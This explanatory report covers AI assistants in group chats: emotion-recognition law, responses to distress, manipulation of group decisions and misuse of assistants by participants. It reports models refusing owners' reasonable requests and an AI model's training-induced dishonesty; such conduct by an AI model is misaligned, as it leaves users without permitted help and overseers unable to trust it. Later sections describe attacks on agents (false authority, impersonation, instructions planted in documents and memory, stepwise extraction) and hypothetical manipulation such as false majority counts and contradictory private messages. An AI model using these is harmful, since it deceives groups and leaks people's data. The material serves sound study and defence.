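Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has been in place since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* read the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. Inferring emotion from the content of a text falls outside it. For the team's assistant, this produces a sharp division:

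| What the assistant does | Under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Infers from voices on the call that the team is tense | Prohibited |
| Notes that someone raised their voice | Allowed, if it infers no emotion from it |
| Infers from the wording of a chat message that someone is upset | Outside this ban |
| Looks for burnout or depression in faces or voices | Prohibited, even if the aim is to help |

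The exceptions are narrow. The medical one covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, and the guidelines also allow systems that assist employees or students with autism. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not property. An employer could monitor the stress of someone handling dangerous chemicals, for example, but couldn't use the data to assess that person's work.

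The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could read the law differently. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* finds it unclear whether the ban covers tools that infer emotions only as a secondary feature, as a meeting transcriber might. But the Commission lists software that monitors tone in hybrid team calls as an example of a prohibited system, which suggests that employers should at least leave such a feature off.

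The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, does not list the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education among the main changes. Elsewhere, emotion recognition from biometric data is generally legal but counts as high-risk, and the amendment postponed the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 50, which requires those who use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

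The distinction between voice and text is easy to apply, but it doesn't separate harmful uses from harmless ones. A manager can misuse a list of "unhappy" employees whether the software analysed their calls or their messages. Data protection law still applies to both. In 2022, years before the AI Act's ban took effect, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings.

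### Doing without emotion labels

The simplest safeguard is for the assistant not to infer emotions at all. It can still respond to what people say. If a colleague writes, "This is the fourth time the export has failed," the assistant can fix the export without deciding whether the colleague is angry. Not inferring emotions also leaves no record of moods that a manager could read or someone could use to steer the group.

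When feelings do matter, the assistant can ask a question instead of stating a conclusion. "You seem overwhelmed" makes a person agree or argue, while "Would you like to move the deadline?" lets them accept help without confirming anything about their state of mind. A question in front of the group still puts pressure on the person, so the assistant should ask personal questions in a private message and keep the answers out of the channel's memory and summaries.

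Moving to a private channel doesn't suit every situation. If one member insults another in front of the group, a private message to the target may leave them feeling that nobody objected. The assistant could remind everyone of the group's rules without describing anyone's feelings, and leave any discipline to a moderator.

Handing over to a person works only if someone is ready to respond. In the cancer groups, the warnings went to a therapist who was already in the conversation. A workplace assistant that sends an alert at midnight to an inbox nobody is checking gives false reassurance. The company should name trained contacts in advance and tell employees when the assistant will involve those contacts.

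#### Groups that include children

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that the most severe safety failures in emotional conversations with AI involve minors. Its evidence comes from one-to-one use but still gives good reason for stricter settings when a child is in the group. The assistant should not comment on a child's feelings in front of classmates or siblings, act as the child's confidant, or keep a history of their moods.

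If the child may be in danger, the assistant should encourage them to contact a trusted adult and show them how to reach a crisis service. Automatically alerting a parent is risky because the parent may be the source of the danger. A school could instead send the alert to a trained safeguarding lead. Since an assistant often can't tell who is a child, it would be sensible to apply these settings to any group that a school or family sets up.

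### Would such an assistant miss people in distress?

An AI system that ignores emotion may miss someone who needs help but doesn't ask for it. Therapists who lead text-based groups can also overlook signs of distress when several members type at once, according to *Natural Language Processing–Based Virtual Cofacilitator for Online Cancer Support Groups*. In Leung and Ng's study, one therapist directed the group to give a patient more support after receiving a warning.

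This argument is strong for a support group, because members have joined to discuss their distress and a false alarm takes only a moment of a therapist's attention. But one therapist found that most members were above the threshold for a warning, which makes a warning much less useful.

The case for automatic crisis alerts is weaker in a work chat, where real emergencies are rare. If 5 of 10,000 messages came from someone in crisis, a detector that caught 80% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce 4 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. If each alert went to a manager, the false ones would lead the manager to doubt employees' mental health for no reason. Employees who knew this might also stop writing honestly.

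An assistant can avoid most of these problems by responding to explicit statements. If someone writes that they intend to harm themselves, the assistant can treat this as urgent without an emotion label. This approach would still miss people who hide their distress, but the evidence from the cancer groups suggests that emotion recognition would miss many of them too. A manager or colleague they trust and talk to regularly seems more likely to reach them.

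### "I can't do this any more"

A colleague writes "I can't do this any more" in the work chat. They may mean a spreadsheet, the job, a dispute with the manager, or their life. An emotion classifier might correctly label the message as sadness, but that label wouldn't help to distinguish between these meanings.

The earlier messages may show what the colleague meant. If the colleague has just reported that the export failed again, the assistant can offer to run it. If nothing explains the remark, the assistant should not diagnose anyone or post a helpline number in the channel. It could write privately: "I saw your message in the channel. Is it about the work, or are you having a hard time more generally? I'm an AI, but I can help you reach a person." If the colleague meant the spreadsheet, answering takes a few seconds and nobody else sees the question.

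If the colleague replies that they are thinking about suicide, the assistant should ask whether they are in immediate danger, give them the local crisis and emergency numbers, and encourage them to contact someone who can be with them now. It should not tell the manager by default, since the manager has power over the colleague's job and may be part of the problem. If someone's life is in immediate danger, the assistant should alert the company's trained contact and tell the colleague it is doing so. The assistant probably doesn't know where the colleague is, but the contact may.

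If the colleague doesn't reply, the assistant still doesn't know what they meant. It could ask the trained contact to check on them, passing on only the message that the whole channel has already read. The check will sometimes be unnecessary and slightly awkward, but it is reasonable when nothing else explains the message. Asking for one after every complaint about work would become surveillance.

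If a colleague makes an explicit statement about suicide in the channel, the assistant should reply publicly, because everyone has already read it and silence could look like indifference. The reply should be brief and kind, give the crisis number, and ask one person by name to phone the colleague now. Naming someone makes it less likely that all five readers wait for somebody else to act. The assistant should leave the exchange out of the weekly summary.

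## Manipulating a group's opinions and decisions

An assistant that manipulates a group usually does so on somebody's instructions rather than by mistake. In a private chat it can use only its own arguments, but in a group it can also change what each person believes the others think. It can pose as several people, misreport what everyone agreed, tell members different things in private, or side with whoever talks most.

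### Persuasion, pressure and hidden influence

Rational persuasion means offering people reasons they can evaluate, and coercion means restricting their options until only one makes sense. Manipulation is harder to define. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly steers a person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how people decide. One such weakness is the bandwagon effect, the tendency to go along with what others have chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes rival accounts, including one that defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning and another that defines it as pressure short of coercion.

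The accounts give different verdicts when the manager of the six colleagues wants to launch on Friday and the others are undecided:

| What the manager does | Hidden influence? | Bypasses reasoning? | Pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly tells the assistant to report that four people favour Friday, when only two do | Yes | No | A little |
| Announces that the assistant will keep messaging anyone who objects until they agree | No | No | Yes |
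| Openly asks the assistant for the best reasons on each side | No | No | No |

On a strict reading of the bypassing account, giving colleagues the false count is not manipulation, because they still reason sensibly from the wrong number. A looser version would count any non-rational influence as manipulation, but the Encyclopedia points out that this would include dressing up for a job interview.

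Under the hidden-influence account, the false count is manipulation but the open nagging is not. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who pressure others openly have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed, but a manager who announces the plan in advance hasn't tried to hide it. Peer pressure is one of the main things a group adds to a conversation, so a definition that leaves it out is too narrow here. A more useful definition counts both deception and pressure as manipulation, as some philosophers do, though it doesn't explain what the two have in common.

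An assistant can influence a group honestly. It can suggest a compromise or point out a mistake, provided people know who instructed it and for what purpose, its account of their views is accurate, and they can disagree without being worn down.

### False majorities

Agreement among several people is often good evidence. Suppose two options are equally likely to be right, and each adviser picks the right one 70% of the time. One adviser's recommendation raises the chance that an option is right from 50% to 70%. If three advisers independently recommend it, the odds are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a 93% chance. If the advisers are three copies of one model that always agree, the chance stays at 70% because the second and third copies add no information. Someone who runs those copies under three human names can lead a group to put the chance at 93% when it is only 70%.

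Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether several AI agents can sway a person who knows they are AI. They had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The arguments were the same regardless of how many agents presented them. On one topic the agents took the participant's side, and on the other they opposed it.

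When the agents disagreed with them, people facing three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people facing one agent moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one. The share of people who said they had felt pressure to agree was 3% with one agent, 12% with three and 20% with five. The number of agents did not significantly affect how much people relied on the agents' information. People apparently didn't treat agreement among the agents as extra evidence, but some felt uncomfortable being outnumbered.

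The groups had only about thirty people each, and the effect on opinions appeared on only one of the two topics. Song and colleagues suggest that five agents pushed too hard and made people resist, which is plausible but untested. The people with five agents were also about seven years younger on average than the rest, and within that group younger people tended to report more pressure. Age may therefore explain some of the difference in pressure. Each participant was the only human in the conversation and the agents were unanimous, so the experiment can't show how much a single ally would have helped.

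Studies of whether people conform to robots have had mixed results, according to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025). One repeated Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people went along with a group's obviously wrong answer, and found no significant conformity to robots. A later version did find conformity. In another study, children conformed to a group of robots while adults tended to resist, which is a reason to be especially careful about using several AI characters in a classroom.

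*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns of false majorities on a much larger scale. Thousands of coordinated AI personas could create a "synthetic consensus" by adapting to each community and to people's replies, whereas older bot networks were easier to recognise because they mostly repeated the same message. The warning is a forecast, and Song and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that influence keeps growing with the number of voices. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risk in Africa, considers campaigns that combine people and AI more likely than fully automated ones, because effective operations still depend on local networks.

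### The undisclosed accounts on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds.

The researchers describe their method in an unpublished summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For the first, language models received only the post. For the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by a separate model from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software generated sixteen replies to each post, used a model to choose the best in a knockout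 tournament, and posted the winner after a delay of about fifteen minutes.

| Reply | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, with guessed personal details | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers conclude that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. Their data don't establish this, because they randomised only between kinds of AI reply, not between AI and human replies. The AI answered selected posts, quickly, with the best of sixteen drafts, though the researchers did check that speed didn't explain the difference. They also excluded 583 of 1,061 posts because these had since been deleted, which could bias the results in either direction. Posters award deltas publicly, and nobody checked whether they still held their new views a week later.

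Profiling people seems to have gained the researchers very little. The difference between 17% and 18% amounts to about two posts.

The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity and 65% appealed to personal experience. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the invented identities and experiences.

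The experiment also provides little evidence about false majorities, in which several AI accounts pretend to agree. The 1,532 comments appeared in 1,515 different threads, so the accounts almost never joined the same discussion. The experiment does show that people can fail to notice one AI among many human commenters.

#### Consent and the institutional response

Nobody on the forum agreed to take part. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that they had checked every comment for harm. But 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* published a prompt in which the researchers falsely told the profiling model that users had given informed consent.

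The researchers' summary states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding.

The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and informed the forum in April. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish, and the ethics committee said it would adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before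 such studies.

People do behave differently when they know someone is testing them, as the researchers argued, but this doesn't explain why the researchers didn't ask the moderators, who had helped other research teams before. The university's assessment seems to have counted only harm to individuals. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not debating with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

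### Summaries that decide what a group agreed

People often learn what their group decided from a summary. A summariser can lose a minority view by accident, but somebody who controls it can also choose the outcome without writing anything false. Suppose seven neighbours rank three proposals for their street:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Close it to cars | Close it at weekends | Leave it open |
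| 2 | Leave it open | Close it at weekends | Close it to cars |
| 2 | Close it at weekends | Leave it open | Close it to cars |

If the assistant counts first choices, full closure of the street wins with three votes. If it compares the proposals in pairs, weekend closure wins, beating full closure 4 to 3 and no closure 5 to 2. Both results are accurate, so whoever picks the rule after seeing the rankings can pick the winner. The group should therefore agree on the rule before seeing the rankings.

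The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024, makes this rule explicit. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The software then combines the predicted rankings, for instance with the Schulze method. In the neighbours' case, this method would choose weekend closure because that option wins both comparisons. Members vote on the leading drafts and criticise the winner, and the system revises it.

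The 2024 study involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The groups were less divided afterwards, and the researchers replicated their findings in a demographically representative sample. The initial statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. This is good evidence that an AI can write a group statement without simply siding with the majority.

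A preference of 56% is modest, since 50% would mean no difference, and people can prefer a well-written statement that leads to a poor decision. A group becoming less divided isn't necessarily a good sign either, because a manipulator would want that too. The study's main safeguard was letting people vote between the drafts and object to the winner. If a company skipped those steps to save time and relied only on predicted rankings, members could no longer check whether the statement represented them.

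*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's objection to optimising for consensus. Volpe argues that this may conflict with deliberation as understood by Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom the system is named, because Habermas did not want people to structure a discussion so that it ends in consensus. The objection is serious when a group does not need to agree, as in a discussion of religion. But when a team must choose a launch date, a compromise that most members can accept may be the best available result.

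Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* notes that certain groups can be much less willing to accept AI mediation. If they stay away, the statement represents only those who took part, however fairly the software treats them.

Other evidence suggests that AI can widen the range of arguments in a discussion. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, found that a bot did this even when openly labelled as AI. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx propose DeliberationBench, a way to tell good influence from bad. They had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with six AI models, and compared the changes in opinion with those in earlier Deliberative Polls, where people had discussed such proposals with one another. If an AI moves people in roughly the direction that careful discussion does,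 its influence is probably less worrying. But an AI could produce the same change by misleading people, so evaluators still need to examine its methods.

### Different messages and the loudest voice

When an assistant writes to people separately, they can't easily compare what it told them. It could assure a tester that the launch will wait for the final checks and a salesperson that it won't. Both would then support the plan, but each would have a different plan in mind. The assistant could also tell each undecided colleague that all the others have agreed. This would be false at first but become true as they gave in one by one.

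The evidence on tailored arguments is mixed. Personal details made almost no difference on Reddit, but Jaidka and Ahmed cite a randomised trial in which people changed their minds more after debating a personalised AI than after debating a human, and the AI's advantage shrank without personalisation. Private messages could be dangerous to a group even if tailoring never worked, because they stop members from noticing contradictions between them.

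An assistant can also distort a decision by being agreeable. Jaidka and Ahmed cite research in which AI models approved of users' actions substantially more often than people did, and this approval made users surer that they were right. If the manager writes twelve of the twenty messages about the launch, the colleague who objects writes one, and the assistant praises something in each, the manager receives twelve endorsements and the objector one. This can happen without anyone intending it, so it may not count as manipulation, but anyone who notices that the assistant does this can exploit it by writing more messages. The research concerns one-on-one conversations with AI, so the size of the effect in a group is unknown. An assistant could reduce the problem by leaving out praise and summarising each person's position once, however often they repeat it.

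### Whether labels reduce influence

Article 50 of the AI Act requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of disclosure label in the week before the rule took effect. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and measured their support for it on a 100-point scale before and after.

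| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's view |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label made almost no difference. Nearly everyone who saw it remembered it, but 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for written messages. The messages moved 1,601 Americans' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between messages attributed to an AI, messages attributed to a human expert and messages with no label.

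Revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved its effect. The equivalent in the team's channel would be a notice such as "The manager has instructed this assistant to argue for a Friday launch." Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may stop noticing such notices, and that whoever writes them may be dishonest. They recommend making these disclosures binding and open to audit.

In both experiments, each person read or chatted alone. In a group, a label also shows how many of the speakers are human. If the Reddit accounts had been labelled, readers would have known that the trauma counsellor was invented, even if the argument had persuaded them just as much. A good argument from a labelled AI is not manipulation, so a label can be worthwhile without making the AI less persuasive. However, labels don't remove social pressure. Song and colleagues' participants knew that the agents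 were AI, and some still felt pressure to agree.

### Limits on bots, visible messages and detection

A group can reduce that pressure by treating all the agents one person controls as a single participant, with one name and at most one vote. Song and colleagues found that three agents shifted opinions more than one agent making the same arguments, which supports a limit of one rather than three. A company that wants several specialised agents could let them work in the background and have one report. The limit is easy to enforce in a work channel, where an administrator adds the agents, but not in a public forum, where anyone can open another account.

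Summaries should show disagreement as well as the result. *Habermolt* (2026) describes two ways to do this for large groups. Pol.is, a discussion platform, groups people by how they vote on one another's statements and maps where they disagree. Fish and colleagues choose several statements that represent opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. For six colleagues, it is enough to list each view separately in the minutes, as suggested earlier for the Friday launch.

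The simplest protection against contradictory private messages is for the assistant to send everything about a shared decision to the whole group at once. This conflicts with the reasons for keeping messages about health or distress private. Which rule applies can depend on the subject. The assistant may privately ask a colleague whether an evening shift suits them, but it should not privately argue for a launch the group is deciding on. If someone needs the plan explained privately, the assistant can do that and then post the same explanation to the group, leaving out the person's question.

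The Zurich researchers report that no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written their comments. But according to 404 Media's first report, reposted in Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts, hiding their posts without telling the account owners. The Pursuit commentary *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’* asks why Reddit, if it could detect the accounts, waited for the moderators to complain before banning them, and objects that volunteers carry most of the burden.

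Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit has since improved its automated tools, and Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that the site is doing more to verify that users are human. Verification would make it harder to run thirty-four accounts, but it would not stop a real person from pasting in AI-written text, which is how a campaign combining people and AI might work. It could also deter people who discuss abuse or illness only because they are anonymous, so a platform should keep as little identifying information as it can.

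### A truthful count of five to one

Five of six colleagues want to launch on Friday. An AI assistant sends those five an entirely true message that names the sixth as the only person opposed.

On the hidden-influence account, the assistant's reason for sending the message matters. If the five had asked how the vote stood, it was just answering them. If the manager had told it to send the count so that the others would pressure the objector, the purpose was hidden, and the objector would not know why several people had suddenly got in touch. On the account that concerns reasoning, the count is relevant to a vote but is weak evidence about whether the tests are finished. It may not represent five separate judgements, since four people may have followed the manager.

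The objector will probably feel pressure whatever the assistant's purpose was. One of Song and colleagues' participants felt like an outsider "for a split second" after reading the true statement that three agents all agreed. Real colleagues can exert much more pressure than three cartoon avatars, because the objector has to keep working with them.

One way to check for bias is to ask whether the assistant would still have reported the count if five people had opposed the launch and only the manager had favoured it. If it reports the count only when doing so helps the manager, it is manipulating the team, even though the count is accurate.

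People who vote are entitled to know the result, so the assistant should reveal the count, but only after it has collected everyone's view. Otherwise some people may simply join the larger side. It can then give all six people the count and the reason for the objection, naming the objector only if they agree, and ask, "Does anyone know when the tests will be finished?" That question directs the team's attention to the tests, which someone can check before Friday, and away from the person who raised them.

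## Participants who misuse the assistant against others

An assistant doesn't have to sway a whole group to do harm. Any participant may be able to turn it against one other person, because it takes requests from several people and can't always tell whose it should follow. The participant might:

- claim an authority they don't have, for instance by telling the assistant that human resources has approved their request for a colleague's leave record;
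- impersonate somebody, such as the manager;
- plant an instruction in a shared document or in the assistant's memory, for it to follow when someone else uses it;
- have the assistant insult a person or make a degrading picture of them.

People also try to trick assistants in private chats, but there the assistant weighs only one user's instructions, and any victim is usually elsewhere. In the team's channel, the assistant can't simply distrust the guest, who has good reason to ask for the meeting notes but might ask for a colleague's leave record in the next message. The victim often relies on the same assistant, and the victim's colleagues read its replies. Misuse also differs from accidental disclosure because someone who wants the information can keep trying after each refusal.

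### Conflicting orders from a manager and a colleague

To recognise misuse, an assistant needs a rule for deciding whose instructions count. In the formula from Yang and colleagues introduced earlier, the assistant chooses the permitted action with the highest weighted sum of the people's scores. An action is permitted only if it follows both the access rule already described and a precedence rule, under which the assistant may not satisfy a request at the expense of a conflicting one from somebody with more authority.

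Suppose the manager tells the assistant to send customers the launch announcement on Friday, but the colleague running the tests tells it to wait until testing is finished. The scores here are invented.

| Action | Manager | Colleague | Total with weights 3 and 1 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send it on Friday | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Wait for the tests | 2 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Show the manager the objection and ask for confirmation | 7 | 8 | 29 | 15 |

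If the manager's interests count three times as much, the assistant sends the announcement. If both people count equally, it asks for confirmation.

The precedence rule can settle the matter before anyone adds up scores. If the manager has more authority, the assistant is not allowed to wait for the tests or, on a strict reading, even to ask for confirmation. But if the company has put the colleague in charge of deciding when a product is ready, the same rule forbids sending the announcement.

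The formula doesn't determine who sets the weights, ranks the people or writes the access list. If the manager sets the weights, the manager chooses their own. If a team of six votes on them, five members can agree to give the sixth a low weight. The assistant also has to learn the scores from people who may exaggerate. If the colleague convinced it that waiting was worth 40 rather than 10, the assistant would choose waiting even with weights of 3 and 1, unless the precedence rule forbade it.

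Yang and colleagues argue that authority should come from an explicit policy that others can audit, based on things like who owns a task and who has delegated it, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. This seems right, and better than ranking people by seniority, but someone still has to write the policy.

The formula also helps explain how misuse works. An impersonator gets another person's weight and access rights. A planted instruction adds a request that nobody with authority made. The sum leaves out anyone who isn't a user of the assistant, so their interests count only if a hard rule protects them.

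### Muses-Bench

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, a set of three tasks in which they fixed the authority levels and permissions in advance:

- **Conflicting instructions.** Several people send requests at once. A chief executive might want to halt a project that an engineer wants to continue. The model decides which requests to accept and then carries them out.
- **Access control.** The model guards something confidential, such as salary records, over as many as ten rounds of conversation. Some people may see it and others may not. In some versions, people falsely claim permission, apply pressure or play a role.
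- **Meetings.** The model looks for a time that suits everyone who must attend, and often has to ask for details that people haven't mentioned.

The table gives scores out of 100 for nine of the models. The score for choosing requests is an F1 score, which falls if the model accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it should accept. In the access-control task, the privacy score measures whether the model kept information from unauthorised people, and the utility score measures whether it helped authorised ones.

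| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89 | 92 | 98 | 93 | 80 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 | 93 | 91 | 84 | 69 | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97 | 93 | 99 | 74 | 65 | 86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97 | 89 | 99.9 | 60 | 69 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87 | 87 | 95 | 78 | 67 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 80 | 77 | 98 | 63 | 83 |
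| Grok 4.1 Fast | 71 | 80 | 89 | 89 | 47 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57 | 83 | 100 | 61 | 60 | 72 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 30 | 82 | 59 | 23 | 42 |

GLM-5.3 had the highest average of all 26 models, and Llama 3 8B had the lowest. Conflicts between people's requests lowered some models' accuracy much more than others'. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% when requests were compatible to 87% when they conflicted, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%.

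GPT-5.2 never revealed anything to the wrong person, but it often failed people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse. GLM-5.3 scored above 90 on both measures, so a model can protect information and still serve the people entitled to it, at least when somebody has told it exactly who may see what.

#### Privacy over several rounds

Many of the models protected information less well as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score was 99.7 after the first round and 91.1 after the tenth. A test with a single question would have found about one thirtieth of the eventual loss. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 97 to 82 by the fifth round and then stayed there.

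To see whether the group itself caused this, Yang and colleagues reran the conversations on four of the models with only one person speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by about 7 points when it was alone with an attacker and by 20 in a group. The other three models leaked more when alone with the attacker. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing in the group but leaked in 32% of the one-person conversations. Yang and colleagues suggest that the presence of legitimate users keeps these three models following the policy.

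An attacker who learns nothing can still do harm by making the assistant so cautious that it stops helping everyone else. In the same test, all four models served authorised people better when nobody else was present, and GPT-5.2's utility score rose from 60 to almost 100.

#### Limits of the test

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic people and scenarios can't capture the full range of norms in real organisations. Three human annotators rated the plausibility of each of 60 sampled cases, giving an average of 4.2 out of 5, but nobody checked the rest. The meeting scores also depend on which model plays the participants. When the researchers switched to a weaker one, success fell by 3 to 28 points.

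The fixed hierarchy also limits what the scores mean. A high score shows that a model follows the rules it was given, not that those rules are fair. For example, a model that sided with an engineer who had spotted a danger would lose points if the chief executive had ordered otherwise.

### Agents with files, email and memory

In Muses-Bench, the models could only write replies. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six personal agents that could also send email, run programs and remember earlier conversations. Each had an owner, but other people could write to it too. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

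The agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, unless a request looked openly harmful. One researcher claimed to be short of time and got an agent to give him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to give out a social security number from an email, but when asked for the whole email, it forwarded everything, including the number, a bank account and medical details. It apparently recognised the number as private when someone asked for it directly, but didn't check for it in a larger document.

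Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures could happen, not to measure how often they do. The agents also resisted some attempts, for example by refusing to help forge emails.

In *CoSec*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran 208 scenarios on 13 combinations of a model and an agent program, the software that gives the model its memory, files and tools. Each scenario included a legitimate task and an attempt to extract protected information. The agents disclosed that information in 29% to 96% of trials, depending on the combination. Twelve of the 13 combinations completed the legitimate task more than 85% of the time, so a company that checked only task completion would have noticed few problems.

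| How the attacker worked | Average share of trials with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| False authority, impersonation or urgency in messages | 60% |
| Instructions planted in documents or other material | 58% |
| False permissions planted in the agent's memory | 62% |
| Several harmless-looking steps that add up to a disclosure | 70% |

These rates were measured under attack, and ordinary use would produce far fewer disclosures. The automatic checker agreed with human reviewers in 97% of 192 trials, and its mistakes were false alarms, so the true rates may be slightly lower.

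GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy in Muses-Bench, but in CoSec it disclosed protected information in 41% of trials with one agent program and 55% with another. The two benchmarks count failures differently, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap. CoSec gives an agent more ways to disclose something, such as copying it into a shared file. The agent program also affects the results, as Gemini 3.5 Flash disclosed information in 53% of trials with OpenClaw and 77% with Hermes.

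In 96 of the scenarios, someone's role or membership changed before the attack, or two groups merged or separated. The most common error was continuing earlier work as if nothing had changed. In the team's channel, the assistant might keep emailing the guest a weekly summary after the contract had ended. A guest who noticed could keep receiving the summaries by saying nothing, without having to trick the assistant.

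### Speaking for one person against another

An assistant can also represent one person in a conversation with someone whose interests conflict with that person's. Suppose it is asking $15,000 for a car, and the seller has privately told it to accept no less than $12,000. A buyer who gets the assistant to reveal that minimum is using the assistant against the seller.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models in such situations. A model failed if it leaked information, made an unwarranted concession, or refused a reasonable request from its owner. Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of cases. GPT-5 failed in 71% and Qwen3.5 27B in 75%, almost entirely because they refused too much. For example, a model might treat an owner's notes as secret when the owner asked for a summary of them.

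Li and Shi also wrote instructions that told models to treat the other party as a stranger whose urgency and credentials prove nothing. In a single run, these instructions cut the failure rate of Qwen3 32B from 25% to 12%, but raised that of GPT-5 mini, which already refused too much, from 44% to 76%.

They conclude that there is a structural trade-off between leaks and wrongful refusals, since none of their methods made both rare. In support, they cite Anthropic's report that training against adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7, and that after Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, the model was easier to scam.

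The trade-off is real for the methods they tried, but one of their results suggests that it isn't fixed. In a separate test of 12 cases, their instructions made a model refuse its owner's requests in nine because it mistook the owner for the other party. When the researchers labelled each message with whom the model was addressing, these refusals fell to three, and leaks did not become more common. Better information about who is present can reduce wrongful refusals without loosening the rules. Like GLM-5.3's results on Muses-Bench, this is a reason to doubt that the limit is structural. The test is small, though, and a practised human negotiator might do better than the language model that played the opponent.

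*Loyal Agents* (2026) attributes the problem to the fact that developers usually train models to be helpful, harmless and honest towards a single person, whereas loyalty requires keeping information from one party for the sake of another.

### Sexualised images on X

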